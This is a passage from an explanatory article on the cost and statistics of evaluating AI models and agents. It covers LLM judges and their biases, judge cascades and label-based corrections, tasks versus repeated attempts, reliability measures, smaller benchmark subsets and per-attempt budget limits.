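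Without the reference, the small judges got the ranking badly wrong. The answers came from six systems built on Qwen3-14B, five of which could look things up. The sixth answered from memory and was right 4.2% of the time, yet both small judges ranked it first. As a judge, Qwen3-14B accepted 67.9% of the sixth system's wrong answers, probably in part because it was checking them against the same memory that had produced them.

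Giving Opus the retrieved passages instead of the reference barely helped (κ = 0.576), since eight passages can't confirm a median taken over hundreds of papers. Opus rejected a third of the correct answers but accepted enough wrong ones that the average score it gave, 20.8%, was close to the true 20.4%. Comparing only average scores would have missed these errors.

### Long deliverables and expert work

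ProfBench's criteria contain much of the expertise needed for grading, so its results are limited evidence that small judges can grade expert work. One criterion is whether a report on vaccine finance states that breaching a liquidity policy could harm the issuer's credit rating. Checking for that statement takes careful reading but little knowledge of finance, so a good rubric works like a partial reference answer. ProfBench's prompts were also short, at around 1,600 tokens. PaperBench's judge had to read about 120,000 tokens per criterion and decide whether code implemented a method correctly, and GPT-4o mini did only modestly better than guessing at this task.

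Detailed rubrics have let fairly cheap judges work in other expert fields too. In *LexRubric* (2026), an open model with 27 billion parameters agreed with three legal experts on 79% of rubric items, with a kappa of 0.589. *Idea2Plan* (2025), a benchmark of research planning, reports that GPT-5 was the most accurate judge and GPT-4.1-mini the most cost-effective. Results are worse in some looser settings. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) reports that automatic grades on a Polish qualifying exam in procurement law diverged substantially from the examining committee's.

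It's harder still to grade answers that the judge couldn't have produced itself. In *JudgeBench*, Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) argue that judges need to be stronger as models' responses grow more sophisticated. But a judge that spots an error may still give the wrong grade. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) describes cases in which a judge gave too much credit to a student's plausible but flawed proof, in two of them despite identifying the key mistake. A larger model wouldn't necessarily fix that, though stricter scoring instructions might.

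The direction of the error isn't predictable either. Every judge in *Idea2Plan* was too lenient, while the three in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) were systematically stricter than the experts. An evaluator therefore has to measure the error on its own tasks instead of using a correction from another benchmark.

### Judges that favour their own family

A language model often prefers its own text or text from a related model. When Verga and colleagues had GPT-4 rank chat models, it placed another version of GPT-4 second, while a ranking based on human votes placed that version fourth. On a set of factual questions that required several searches, each model that also served as a judge gave itself a higher score than the other judges gave it.

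Judges favor models from their own provider less in some recent tests. *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (2026), which covers early literacy in English and Kiswahili, used three judges and counted how often each one passed a short answer that the other two failed. No judge did this meaningfully more often for models from its own provider. In ProfBench, GPT-5 at minimal effort scored OpenAI's o3 within a point of the human grades but marked two rival models down by 5 points or more. At medium effort, the gap shrank to 1.2 points.

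A judge doesn't always favor models from its own developer. GPT-4.1 nano marked o3 down by 14.5 points and xAI's Grok 4 by only 0.7, although OpenAI makes both nano and o3. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites work that links a judge's preference to how familiar the text is to it, as well as to which model wrote the text.

The usual remedy is a panel of judges from different companies. Verga and colleagues combined Cohere's Command R, Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku and OpenAI's GPT-3.5, which together cost less than a seventh as much as GPT-4. The panel agreed with human graders more than GPT-4 did on all three sets of simple factual questions (on one of them, its kappa was 0.763 against GPT-4's 0.627). On questions that needed several searches, its scoring was also more even across the tested models than any single judge's. But Haiku alone beat the panel on one of the three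 simple sets, and the comparison used GPT-4's original prompt, not the improved one.

Voting works well if the judges are about equally good and make different mistakes. Three judges that are each right 80% of the time, with independent errors, produce a correct majority 89.6% of the time (3 × 0.8² − 2 × 0.8³). Neither condition is safe to assume. In *Training AI Co-Scientists*, GPT-5 agreed with the human majority on 75.3% of 100 comparisons, while a majority vote of three judges agreed on only 69.2%. The sample is small enough that the drop could be chance, but the vote didn't bring the gain expected from independent errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found direct evidence of shared mistakes. On all seven of its sets of graded work, the judges agreed with one another more than with the human labels, so agreement within a panel is weak evidence that the panel is right.

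Drawing one judge from a panel for each verdict, as Artificial Analysis does in AA-Briefcase, spreads out the judges' bias toward their own model families but doesn't remove it. If each judge gave its own family an extra 3 points, models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google would each gain about 1 point on average, and models from other companies would gain nothing.

### Passing uncertain cases to a larger judge

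An evaluator doesn't have to choose one judge for everything. In a cascade, a cheap judge grades every output and passes the cases it is unsure about to a more expensive one. The cost per output is

cheap judge's cost + share passed on × expensive judge's cost

In the earlier GDP.pdf example, grading one model cost $3.50 with GPT-6 Luna and $280 with GPT-6.2 Astra. If Luna referred a fifth of the criteria to Astra, the cascade would cost about $60, nearly all of it for Astra. The saving therefore depends mostly on how often the cheap judge is confident, and the quality of the grading depends on whether it is right in those cases.

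Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, worked out how to set the confidence threshold for judges that choose the better of two responses. They estimate confidence by prompting the judge several times, each time with examples of a different human annotator's choices, and averaging the probabilities it assigns to each response. Confidence is low if the simulated annotators disagree. Asking the judge for its confidence didn't work well, because even GPT-4 was overconfident.

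They then set the threshold using about 500 comparisons that humans had already decided. They started with a very strict threshold and lowered it step by step, each time calculating an upper confidence bound on how often the judge would disagree with humans. They kept the last threshold where the bound was still below the target disagreement rate. This guarantees the chosen level of agreement with 90% probability, as long as the comparisons are representative. If the strongest judge isn't confident either, the cascade gives no verdict.

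On comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote on models' responses, the researchers set a target of 80% agreement with humans. A cascade of Mistral-7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 cost 21.5% as much as using GPT-4 alone. It judged only 77.6% of the comparisons and agreed with humans on 80.2% of those, whereas GPT-4 alone judged all of them and agreed with humans on 77.8%. A cascade without GPT-4 cost 12.6% as much as GPT-4 alone and judged 68.3% of the comparisons.

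Leaving the undecided comparisons out of a benchmark would remove the hardest part of the test, since humans also disagreed about them more often. If people decided them instead, they would have to judge 224 out of every 1,000 comparisons, which could easily cost more than the cascade saves. The confidence estimate can be expensive as well. With a target of 85% and five simulated annotators per judge, the cascade cost 2.8 times as much as asking GPT-4 once.

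Cascades can also reduce the cost of rubric grading. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, the cascades started with decision models, a cheaper kind of grader. A cascade matched the best language-model judge for under half its cost on all seven sets when the judges graded one criterion at a time, and on four when they graded the whole rubric at once. A cascade can't catch an error that the cheap judge makes confidently, but in these tests the expensive judges often made the same errors.

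### Correcting a cheap judge with a few trusted labels

If the evaluator needs only a model's average score, individual verdicts can be wrong as long as the average error is known. The evaluator has the cheap judge grade every output, has experts grade a random sample, and combines the two:

corrected score = experts' average on the sample + λ × (judge's average on all outputs − judge's average on the sample)

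Suppose the judge passes 48% of all outputs and 52% of the sample, which was evidently a little easier than the rest. If the experts pass 45% of the sample, the corrected score with λ = 1 is 45 + (48 − 52) = 41%.

The weight λ controls how much the estimate relies on the judge. If the judge has graded far more outputs than the experts, the best choice of λ multiplies the variance of the estimate by 1 − r², where r is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true ones. The number of expert labels needed for a given precision therefore falls by a factor of

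1 ÷ (1 − r²)

The factor is 1.3 at a correlation of 0.5, 2.8 at 0.8 and 5.3 at 0.9. For Opus 5.5 on the solar-cell questions, the published error rates imply a factor of over 25 with the reference and about 1.4 without it. For Qwen3-14B without the reference, the factor is 1.01, so its verdicts would save almost nothing.

*Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2025) proves that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it grades, the correction can at best halve the number of expert labels. This limit matters most for the newest models. For example, if the tested model and the judge are each right 90% of the time, then in the best case the judge catches every wrong answer but also rejects one in nine correct ones. Then r² is 0.44, and the correction reduces the number of expert labels by a factor of 1.8. A correlation of 0.8 is out of reach under these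 conditions. Dorner and colleagues measured even smaller savings in practice.

Halving the labels can still save a lot of money when experts are expensive. PaperBench estimates that human grading costs $1,200 per paper, so needing 10 expert grades instead of 20 would save $12,000. But the formula assumes plentiful judge verdicts, and each verdict needs an output to grade. When one attempt costs $400, the evaluator may be able to afford only twice as many outputs as expert labels. A correlation of 0.8 then reduces the number of labels needed by a factor of only 1.5.

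Another way to correct the score uses the judge's error rates directly. If the judge passes a share T of correct answers and a share F of wrong ones, then

true accuracy = (reported accuracy − F) ÷ (T − F)

With Qwen3-14B judging without the reference, the reported accuracy was 48.4%. Correcting this with T = 58.9% and F = 45.7% gives 20.5%, almost exactly the true figure. The result is fragile because T and F are so close. If the evaluator's estimate of F were one point too high, the corrected accuracy would be about 14%. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds these error rates into the estimate and lets them vary between kinds of output.

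The judge's error rates also vary between tested models. The same judge accepted 67.9% of the wrong answers from the system that worked from memory, so it must have passed at least 65% of that system's answers overall. Applying the average error rates to that system would give a "corrected" accuracy of over 140%. The trusted labels therefore have to include outputs from every model being compared, so the cost of expert labels grows with the number of models. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) used 300 expert panel scores across ten tested models to calibrate a jury of three frontier models, which was consistently stricter than the experts. An average of 30 scores per tested model leaves little data for checking whether the jury was equally strict with all ten.

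### Replacing a judge

A judge that was good enough last year may be too weak for this year's answers, or its provider may withdraw it. In August, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced GPT-4o, Qwen3 235B and Gemini 3 Flash Preview with GPT-5.6 Luna as the judge for three benchmarks. It chose Luna for its agreement with human judgment in the company's own validation tests. Most models' scores on the Intelligence Index changed by less than a point, and the same models stayed at the top. The largest change was a gain of 2.7 points for Meta's Muse Spark 1.2, which is more than the gap between some leading models. Not all of the change was due to the judge, because the same update introduced a new version of a customer-service benchmark. Artificial Analysis updated all of its published scores, so its current leaderboard doesn't mix old and new judges.

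Scores from different organisations often come from different judges. For GDP.pdf, Artificial Analysis warns that its results aren't directly comparable with those of Surge AI, the company that created the benchmark. Surge AI sends the raw PDF to the model's provider and uses Gemini 3.5 Flash as the judge, while Artificial Analysis sends extracted text and page images and uses GPT-5.6 Luna. A model's two scores could therefore differ because of the document format, the judge or both. Having both judges grade the same stored answers would be a cheap way to isolate the judge's effect, but isolating the effect of the format would require running the models again.

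Regrading is usually much cheaper than rerunning, unless the judge is expensive. In PaperBench, regrading a stored submission with o3-mini cost about a sixth as much as a new attempt by the o1 agent, and the new attempt would also need grading. Regrading with o1 cost about twice as much as a new attempt.

Regrading also gives a cleaner comparison, because with the same outputs any difference comes from the judges. If two judges disagreed on 5% of 500 outputs, the shift in the average score would have a standard error of about 1 percentage point. If the second judge graded a fresh run instead, the standard error would be about 3 points at a pass rate of about a third, because the model's answers would also have changed by chance.

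All of this requires the evaluator to have kept the outputs. That means a text file for a question-and-answer benchmark, but for an agent it means every file the agent submitted, along with any logs and results that the rubric refers to. If those are missing and the provider has since withdrawn the tested model, the old score can't be updated.

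## How many tasks and repeats a budget buys

Even with a perfect judge, a benchmark score depends partly on chance. The tasks are only a sample of those that could have been included, and a model that passes a task on one attempt may fail it on the next. Adding tasks reduces both sources of error, while repeating the same tasks reduces only the second. An attempt at a new task costs about as much as a repeat of an old one, so how an evaluator splits the budget between them affects the score's precision.

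### The error in one model's score

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats a benchmark's tasks as a random sample from a much larger pool of possible tasks. On each task, a model has a true pass rate, meaning the share of attempts that would succeed over a very long series. With n tasks and k attempts at each,

variance of the score = B/n + W/(nk)

B, the between-task variance, measures how much true pass rates differ from task to task. W, the within-task variance, is the average of p(1 − p) over all tasks, where p is a task's true pass rate. A task that the model always passes or always fails adds nothing to W, and one that it passes half the time adds the most. The standard error is the square root of the total. About 95% of the time, the measured score falls within two standard errors of the true one.

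The cost is proportional to nk. Doubling the number of attempts per task therefore costs as much as doubling the number of tasks, but it halves only the second term.

Suppose a model passes 50% of attempts on the 66 tasks of Terminal-Bench 4.0, with a between-task variance of 0.15 and a within-task variance of 0.10. In the table, each attempt costs $2.65, the same as the cached Fable 5.2 attempt in the earlier worked example.

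| Design | Attempts | Cost | Standard error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 66 tasks, 1 attempt each | 66 | $175 | 6.2 points |
| 66 tasks, 3 attempts each | 198 | $525 | 5.3 points |
| 66 tasks, 8 attempts each | 528 | $1,399 | 5.0 points |
| 198 tasks, 1 attempt each | 198 | $525 | 3.6 points |

Spending $525 on new tasks lowers the standard error by 2.6 points, compared with less than a point for repeats. Even unlimited repeats would leave a standard error of 4.8 points, because 66 tasks are a small sample.

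The variances in this example are assumptions, but published results suggest 0.10 is a reasonable value for W. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) reports ten runs on the 500 software problems of SWE-bench Verified for each of twelve setups, which combined three open-weight models with two harnesses and two sampling settings. The standard deviation between a setup's runs was typically 1.5 percentage points. With the tasks fixed, the variance between runs is W/n, so W was about 500 × 0.015², or 0.11.

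Three attempts per task give another estimate of W, equal to a third of the share of tasks with mixed outcomes. On *E-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of multi-step tool use, Kimi-K3 passed 87.6% of the tasks at least once and 58.8% all three times, so 28.8% had mixed outcomes and W was about 0.10. For GPT-5.5, W was about 0.08.

The formula also assumes the tasks are independent. Miller found that on a reading test with many questions about each passage, the true standard error was three times the one calculated as if the questions were independent. AA-Briefcase may have a similar problem, since its 91 tasks come from only four business scenarios. Understated standard errors may be common. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that typical evaluation software reports standard errors 40 to 60% too small.

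### When repeats are worth buying

Evaluators often repeat tasks because they have no more of them, and new ones cost money to write. If each task costs F to write, the evaluator tests M models and an attempt costs c, minimising the variance for a fixed total budget gives

best number of attempts per task = √(W/B × F/(Mc))

If the variances stay the same and each task costs $1,000 to write, an evaluator testing 20 models at $2.65 per attempt should run each model three or four times on each task. With 100 models, the best number of attempts falls to between one and two, because the cost of writing each task is spread over more models. The number also falls when attempts are more expensive. At $25 per attempt and 20 models, the evaluator should run each model about once on each task and spend the rest of the budget on new tasks.

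Artificial Analysis usually runs more repeats on the smaller benchmarks in its Intelligence Index. It makes five attempts at each of the 40 CritPt problems and 100 GDP.pdf tasks, three at each Terminal-Bench 4.0 task, and one at each question in the two largest sets, HLE-Diamond and AA-Omniscience. AA-Briefcase is an exception, with one attempt at each of its 91 tasks. Cost could be the reason, since an attempt can last 500 turns, but the company doesn't give a reason in its published methodology. The grading may also make repeats less necessary, because each submission gets many rubric verdicts and pairwise comparisons, which contain more information than a single pass or fail.

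### Comparing two models on the same tasks

Repeats are worth more in a comparison. If two models attempt the same tasks, a set that happens to be easy raises both scores, and much of that error cancels when the evaluator subtracts one score from the other. If both models have the same B and W, and r is the correlation between their true pass rates across tasks, then

variance of the difference = (2B(1 − r) + 2W/k)/n

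A higher correlation makes the first term smaller. Most of the remaining variance is within-task variance, which repeats do reduce. The table continues the example with an assumed correlation of 0.8.

| Standard error of | 66 tasks, 1 attempt | 66 tasks, 3 attempts | 198 tasks, 1 attempt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One model's score | 6.2 | 5.3 | 3.6 |
| The difference, with separate sets of tasks | 8.7 | 7.5 | 5.0 |
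| The difference, with the same tasks | 6.3 | 4.4 | 3.6 |

Running each task three times instead of once reduces the error in a single score by 14% and the error in the paired difference by 30%. Tripling the number of tasks instead reduces either error by 42% in every row. In Miller's example with 198 questions, asking each question ten times instead of once reduces the smallest gap that a comparison would usually detect from 13.2 points to 7.5. By the same formula, using ten times as many questions would reduce it to 4.2.

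When two agents attempt each task once, only the tasks that one passes and the other fails help show which is better. If the agents are equally good, the probability that the same agent passes all m of these tasks is 2 × (1/2)^m, which is 6.3% for five tasks and 3.1% for six. A gap must therefore be at least six tasks, or 9.1 points on Terminal-Bench 4.0, to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

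Srinivasan and Menzies (2026), in *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks*, applied this kind of test to seven benchmarks from Princeton's HAL leaderboard. They looked at each step along the Pareto frontier from one agent to the next more expensive one, and in 27 of 35 steps they couldn't rule out chance as the reason for the gain. On 48 software problems, the leader cost $170.78 to run and solved seven more problems than an agent that cost $34.16, but even that gap of 14.6 points wasn't significant after a correction for the number of comparisons. (The researchers recalculated these costs from token logs, after finding published figures up to 11.7 times too high where HAL appeared to have counted cached tokens twice.)

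Two agents may differ in quality even when the test finds no significant difference between them. Srinivasan and Menzies could confirm that the true gap was within 10 points for only 4.8% of the pairs on that benchmark. On the set of 307 programming-contest problems, by contrast, all four steps along the frontier were significant.

A team improving a coding agent may only want to know whether a change raises its score on SWE-bench Verified. Because the set of tasks is fixed, variance between tasks doesn't add to the uncertainty, and the budget is best spent on repeats. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that detecting a gain of 2 points takes about nine runs of each version, and a gain of 1 point takes 36. *EarlyEval* lists the cost of one run with GPT-5.5 as $760, so comparing two versions would cost about $13,700 for the larger gain and $54,700 for the smaller.

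Making the model less random doesn't avoid the cost of repeated runs. Sampling temperature controls how often a model picks a word other than its most likely one, and at zero it should always pick the most likely. Bjarnason and colleagues still found differences between runs at zero, because the software that serves models isn't fully deterministic. In one case, an agent's reasoning was identical in two runs for 93 tokens. It then planned to "search for" a piece of code in one run and to "check" it in the other, which led to different commands and eventually to one failure and one success. Setting the temperature to zero also cut one agent's score from 31.4% to 20.4% without making the score more stable.

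### Measuring reliability

An average score of 50% can come from an agent that always passes the same half of the tasks or from one that passes every task half of the time. A business that wants to leave an agent unsupervised would probably prefer the first. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a simulation of customer service, introduced a measure that distinguishes the two. The measure, pass^k, is the probability that all k attempts at a task succeed, averaged over tasks. The older pass@k is the probability that at least one succeeds.

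To estimate pass^k, the evaluator makes at least k attempts at each task and calculates the share of possible groups of k attempts in which every attempt passed. Suppose an agent passes a task in six of eight attempts. Of the 28 possible pairs of attempts, 15 contain two passes, so the estimate for two attempts is 54%. For four attempts it is 15 of 70 groups, or 21%, and for eight it is zero.

OpenAI's GPT-4o passed about 61% of its attempts at the retail tasks in τ-bench, but it passed all eight attempts on only about 25% of the tasks. If every task had been equally hard for GPT-4o, it would have passed all eight attempts on only about 2% of them (0.61⁸). It was therefore very reliable on some tasks and erratic on many others.

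Agents newer than GPT-4o are also inconsistent from one run to the next. On E-Bench, Kimi-K3 passed 73.8% of single attempts, but the share of tasks it passed in all three attempts was 15 points lower. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of office software, reports that a Qwen model scored 0.80 in one run of an expense-reimbursement task and 0.10 in another.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran the broadest study of the problem, *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. They tested 15 models, from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on the 165 GAIA tasks and on the 26 τ-bench airline tasks without known errors. Each model tried every task five times. They measured the consistency of outcomes by averaging (2p − 1)² over the tasks, where p is the share of attempts at a task that passed. A task with five passes or five failures scores 1, and a task with three passes scores 0.04.

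Rabanser and colleagues found that consistency was low for all the models, and that overall reliability improved only slightly over 24 months of releases while accuracy rose much more. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. They suggest this is because larger models have more ways to approach a task, but the measure may explain part of the result, since a model that fails a task every time is scored as perfectly consistent. The study also used only one harness per benchmark.

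The five attempts per task add up to 14,325, about two thirds as many as in HAL's original evaluation. The study needed further runs to test reworded prompts, faulty tools and altered data formats. Princeton University says HAL has paused adding new models because of its work on reliability.

*AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* estimates that running everything eight times would have raised HAL's bill from $40,000 to about $320,000. The article says a "statistically credible" evaluation would need eight repeats, but the right number depends on the question. The example above shows that, for estimating an average score, money is better spent on new tasks, if they are available, than on eight attempts per task. Eight attempts are necessary, however, to measure how often a model succeeds on all eight.

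Even then, the evaluator can stop at the first failure, because an agent that has failed a task once can't pass it eight times out of eight. With GPT-4o's results on the retail tasks, this would have taken between 3.1 and 5.3 attempts per task on average. That saves between a third and three fifths of the attempts, but the evaluator then can't tell whether the agent usually passes the tasks it failed once.

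### Smaller sets of questions

Evaluators can also cut the cost of a benchmark by running only part of it. This works well for benchmarks of short questions. In *Efficient Benchmarking (of Language Models)*, Perlitz, Bandel and colleagues (2023) studied HELM, whose main ranking used 65,000 examples from 16 kinds of task. The ranking of models was nearly the same with a tenth of the examples, and the models still fell into the same small groups with a four-hundredth.

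Flash-HELM first estimates a new model's rank from a few examples, then runs more only if the model may belong near the top. This reduced computation by a factor of 100 to 200 and changed the ranking only slightly.

HELM could lose so many examples because it had far more than it needed. If its score were a simple pass rate of 50%, 65,000 examples would give a standard error of 0.2 percentage points, and a hundredth as many would raise it to only 2 points. Removing whole kinds of task did much more harm, since the ranking depended heavily on which kinds HELM included. Even the full benchmark couldn't reliably separate the best model from the second best.

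Item response theory (IRT), which psychologists developed for designing exams, can reduce the number of questions further by using the results of earlier models. It assumes that each model has an ability θ, and that each question has a difficulty b and a discrimination a, which measures how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. The probability of a correct answer is

P = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

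The method has four steps:

1. Collect the answers of many earlier models to every question, and find the abilities, difficulties and discriminations that fit them best.
2. Choose a small set of informative questions that together represent the benchmark.
3. Run the new model on those questions and find the ability that best explains its answers.
4. Use the formula to predict how the model would do on the questions it didn't see, and combine the predictions with its actual answers.

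Very easy and very hard questions do little to distinguish between models. If questions have a discrimination of 1, two models with abilities of 0 and 1 would answer a question of difficulty −4 correctly 98.2% and 99.3% of the time, so their results would almost always be the same. At a difficulty of 0.5, they would be right 38% and 62% of the time. The information in an answer is proportional to a²P(1 − P), where a is the question's discrimination and P is the model's chance of answering correctly. For a given discrimination, it is highest when P is 50%.

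The Hugging Face article reports that tinyBenchmarks, a 2024 project, used IRT to cut MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, from 14,000 questions to 100 with an error of about 2%. A score on 100 random questions would have a standard error of up to 5 points. The extra precision comes from earlier models' answers, so it depends on the same questions being hard for the new model.

### Why agent benchmarks shrink less

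Agent benchmarks don't have thousands of tasks, so there is less room to cut them. Terminal-Bench 4.0 has 66, too few to cut by a factor of 100. Each task's difficulty is also harder to estimate, because there are fewer earlier results to use and difficulty depends on the harness as well as the model.

*Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) therefore uses a simpler rule and keeps only the tasks that between 30% and 70% of earlier agents passed. This removed 44% to 70% of the tasks on seven benchmarks, making the task sets 1.8 to 3.3 times smaller (the Hugging Face article rounds this to 2 to 3.5 times). On an eighth benchmark, SciCode, only four of the 65 tasks fell in that range, too few for the method to work.

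The smaller sets ranked agents in nearly the same order as the full benchmarks, with an average rank correlation of 0.94 and a worst case of 0.87. Random sets of the same size did equally well on Terminal-Bench 2.0 and almost as well on GAIA. They did much worse on Online Mind2Web, where the average correlation was 0.81 and the worst draw gave 0.54.

These correlations probably overstate how well the method works. An agent's full score includes its results on the chosen tasks, from the same attempts, so a lucky pass raises both the subset score and the full score. The full ranking is also partly noise. Srinivasan and Menzies couldn't statistically distinguish the two agents in 40% of pairs on the smaller version of SWE-bench, so a subset that reproduces that ranking also reproduces some differences that are due to chance.

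The rule may reduce cost by more than it reduces the number of tasks, because it removes many of the hardest tasks, which tend to be expensive. In Srinivasan and Menzies' data, software problems that fewer than 30% of agents solved cost an average of $4.38 per attempt, and problems of middling difficulty cost $2.59. Keeping only the 27 middling problems out of 48 would retain 56% of the tasks but 44% of the cost. For the same reason, the average cost on such a subset was about 20% lower than on the full benchmark.

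### Deciding when to stop

An adaptive evaluation uses early results to decide what to run next. Srinivasan and Menzies tested one such method, successive halving, as a way for a team to choose an agent. The team gives every candidate the same small amount of money to spend on tasks, drops the half with the lowest scores, and repeats this with the rest. Most of the money then goes to the agents that are hardest to tell apart.

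A simulation of this used stored results from 34 runs, which would cost $5,400 to repeat in full. The target was lenient, requiring a method to choose an affordable agent that wasn't significantly worse than the best one in 80% of cases. Successive halving met it for $354, or 6.6% of the full cost, while running every agent on random tasks took $756. With a quarter of the full budget, successive halving found the actual top scorer only 60.5% of the time, though its choices were on average just 1.4 points worse. The simulation also gave the method the cost of each attempt in advance. With that information, it was the cheapest or tied for cheapest on all seven benchmarks, but without it, it was the cheapest on only four.

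When testing a single model, the evaluator can stop once the score is precise enough. *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (2026) applies this to 206 models that answer questions about images. Stopping when the margin of error reached ±2.5 points saved 80% of the cost. The method uses sequential tests, which account for repeated checks of the results. Ordinary confidence intervals would be too narrow, because each check is another chance to stop on a lucky streak. Most agent benchmarks would run out of tasks before reaching a margin of ±2.5 points, which takes more than 1,500 independent tasks at a pass rate of 50%.

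*EarlyEval* instead ends individual attempts early. It trains two small classifiers on earlier agents' attempts, one to predict success and one to predict failure. Both use signs such as repeated commands, error messages and test results. The attempt ends when either classifier's confidence is high enough. In one 45-step attempt, the agent had made its only code change, a correct one, by step 23.

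On SWE-bench Verified, this removed 26% of the steps and 33% of the input tokens, and changed an agent's score by an average of 1.1 points. Input tokens fell by a larger percentage than steps because the last turns are the longest. But most of that input would normally be cached, so the dollar saving could be smaller than the token saving.

Skipping tasks at random would do about as well as *EarlyEval*. At a pass rate of 50%, leaving out 26% of the 500 problems would also change a score by about 1.1 points on average. With a looser threshold, *EarlyEval* removed 63% of the steps and changed scores by 4.1 points, while skipping 63% of the problems would change them by about 2.3. *EarlyEval* compares better with random skipping on smaller benchmarks, such as Toolathlon, where it removed 23% of the steps across 108 tool-use tasks and changed scores by only 0.9 points.

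The errors vary by agent. On TerminalBench, *EarlyEval* used only the failure classifier to rank agents, which can lower a score but never raise it, and penalises agents that recover late. One agent lost 4.6 points, compared with an average of 2.0. The method removed 18% of the steps with unfamiliar harnesses, compared with 25% with unfamiliar models. *DynSTEER* (2026), a competing method that reviews attempts stage by stage, criticises *EarlyEval* for predicting failures without explaining them and for ignoring hazardous actions. That is a serious drawback in a safety test, because the results would miss any harmful action the agent would have taken after the stopping point.

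### What a smaller test can miss

Subsets of tasks preserve agents' rankings better than their scores. In Ndzomga's tests, the rank correlation stayed between 0.90 and 0.96 even when the new agents differed from those used to choose the tasks, but the subsets predicted as little as 54% of the variation in full scores, down from 90%. Both results use the best task-selection method for each benchmark, which an evaluator wouldn't know in advance. Ndzomga recommends against using subsets for claims about absolute capability, so they are unsuitable for deciding whether a model has crossed a fixed safety threshold.

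Rare failures are also easier to miss in a smaller run. If an agent does something destructive in 1% of its attempts, a run of 50 tasks has a 61% chance of never showing it, and a subset of 21 tasks has an 81% chance. A clean result on 50 attempts is consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 6%, and one on 21 attempts with a rate of up to 13%. Repeats help if the failure can happen on any task, but not if only an unusual task triggers it and the subset leaves that task out.

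The middling-difficulty rule works least well for new models. It removes the tasks that almost every earlier agent failed, where a much stronger model would first show a new ability, and the tasks that almost every earlier agent passed, where a new model's unexpected weakness would show. Ndzomga suggests running five to ten agents on the full benchmark before choosing a subset, and returning to the full benchmark after a large jump in capability. Evaluators would therefore pay the full cost again for the models they most want to understand.

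## Limits on what an agent may spend, and how they change the score

The simplest way to control the cost of an attempt is to set a limit in advance, such as the 200 turns and 60 minutes that Garre and colleagues allow on their spreadsheet tasks. The limit stops an agent that is making no progress, but it also stops one that would have succeeded a few turns later, so a benchmark score depends partly on the limit.

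### How a limit ends an attempt

The harness counts what the agent uses and stops calling the model once the count reaches the limit. Each kind of limit is easier on some agents than on others, so the choice of what to count affects their scores.

| Limit | What the harness counts | What changes how far the agent gets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Turns | Calls to the model | How much the agent does in each call |
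| Tokens | Text read and written, often including repeated input | The tokenizer, the length of tool results, whether the harness summarises |
| Time | Minutes or hours since the start | The provider's speed, slow tools |
| Dollars | Token counts multiplied by prices | Price changes, caching |

A token limit allows fewer turns than its size suggests, because the agent rereads the whole conversation on every turn. In the earlier example, where the prompt starts at 10,000 tokens and grows by 2,000 per turn, a limit of 1 million total tokens ends the attempt on turn 28. A limit of 10 million ends it on turn 96, so ten times as many tokens allow only about 3.5 times as many turns.

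A price cut can raise an agent's score under a dollar limit, because the agent can take more turns for the same money. The original SWE-Bench Pro paper limited agents to $2 and 50 turns per software problem. With caching, $2 pays for 23 turns of the worked example at Claude Fable 5's prices and 39 turns at Fable 5.2's. A faster server can likewise raise a score under a time limit. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* doesn't report exactly how long agents take, because the time varies so much with the provider and the setup.

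The model's context window, the most text it can process at once, can also limit a run. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, Artificial Analysis allows 500 steps and never summarises the conversation. If the conversation grew as in the worked example, it would fill a 200,000-token window after about 95 turns.

Evaluators also differ in how they treat unfinished work. On FrontierCode, a set of changes to open-source software, Artificial Analysis grades whatever the agent has done when time runs out. If the agent has to submit an answer, it usually fails when it runs out of budget. An agent that is told its limit can plan around it, and the AA-Briefcase prompt includes the 500-step limit. METR (2026) recommends telling agents their budget, though it isn't clear how much difference this makes.

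### How a limit can reverse a ranking

If the harness records how many tokens each attempt had used when it succeeded, the evaluator can calculate the score for any lower limit without running anything again:

score at limit t = attempts that succeeded within t tokens ÷ all attempts

The table shows two invented models. Model A solves easy tasks quickly and then stalls. Model B takes longer but keeps making progress.

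| Limit per attempt | Model A | Model B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 million tokens | 40% | 25% |
| 5 million | 46% | 42% |
| 10 million | 48% | 50% |
| 50 million | 50% | 65% |

Model A leads model B by 15 points with a limit of 1 million tokens, but trails by 15 with a limit of 50 million. Real models also differ in how many tokens they use. *Inference Time Scaling for Complex Tasks* (2025), from Microsoft, found high variability in token use even between models of similar accuracy.

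The calculation assumes that the agent would have behaved the same way under the lower limit. An agent told it has 50 million tokens might explore first and write its answer late, so its early results would understate what it could do with 1 million.

### The UK AI Security Institute's tests with larger budgets

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measured these curves for real models in tests run with Irregular, an AI security company, and published the results in March 2026 as *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt on its private cybersecurity tasks, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns on its own. Models released since November 2025 performed better with limits 10 to 50 times higher than usual. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

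The success rate rose by roughly the same number of percentage points each time the token budget doubled. In AISI's illustration, a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might reach 30% with 50 million. That is about 5 points per doubling, so the next 5 points would take another 50 million tokens.

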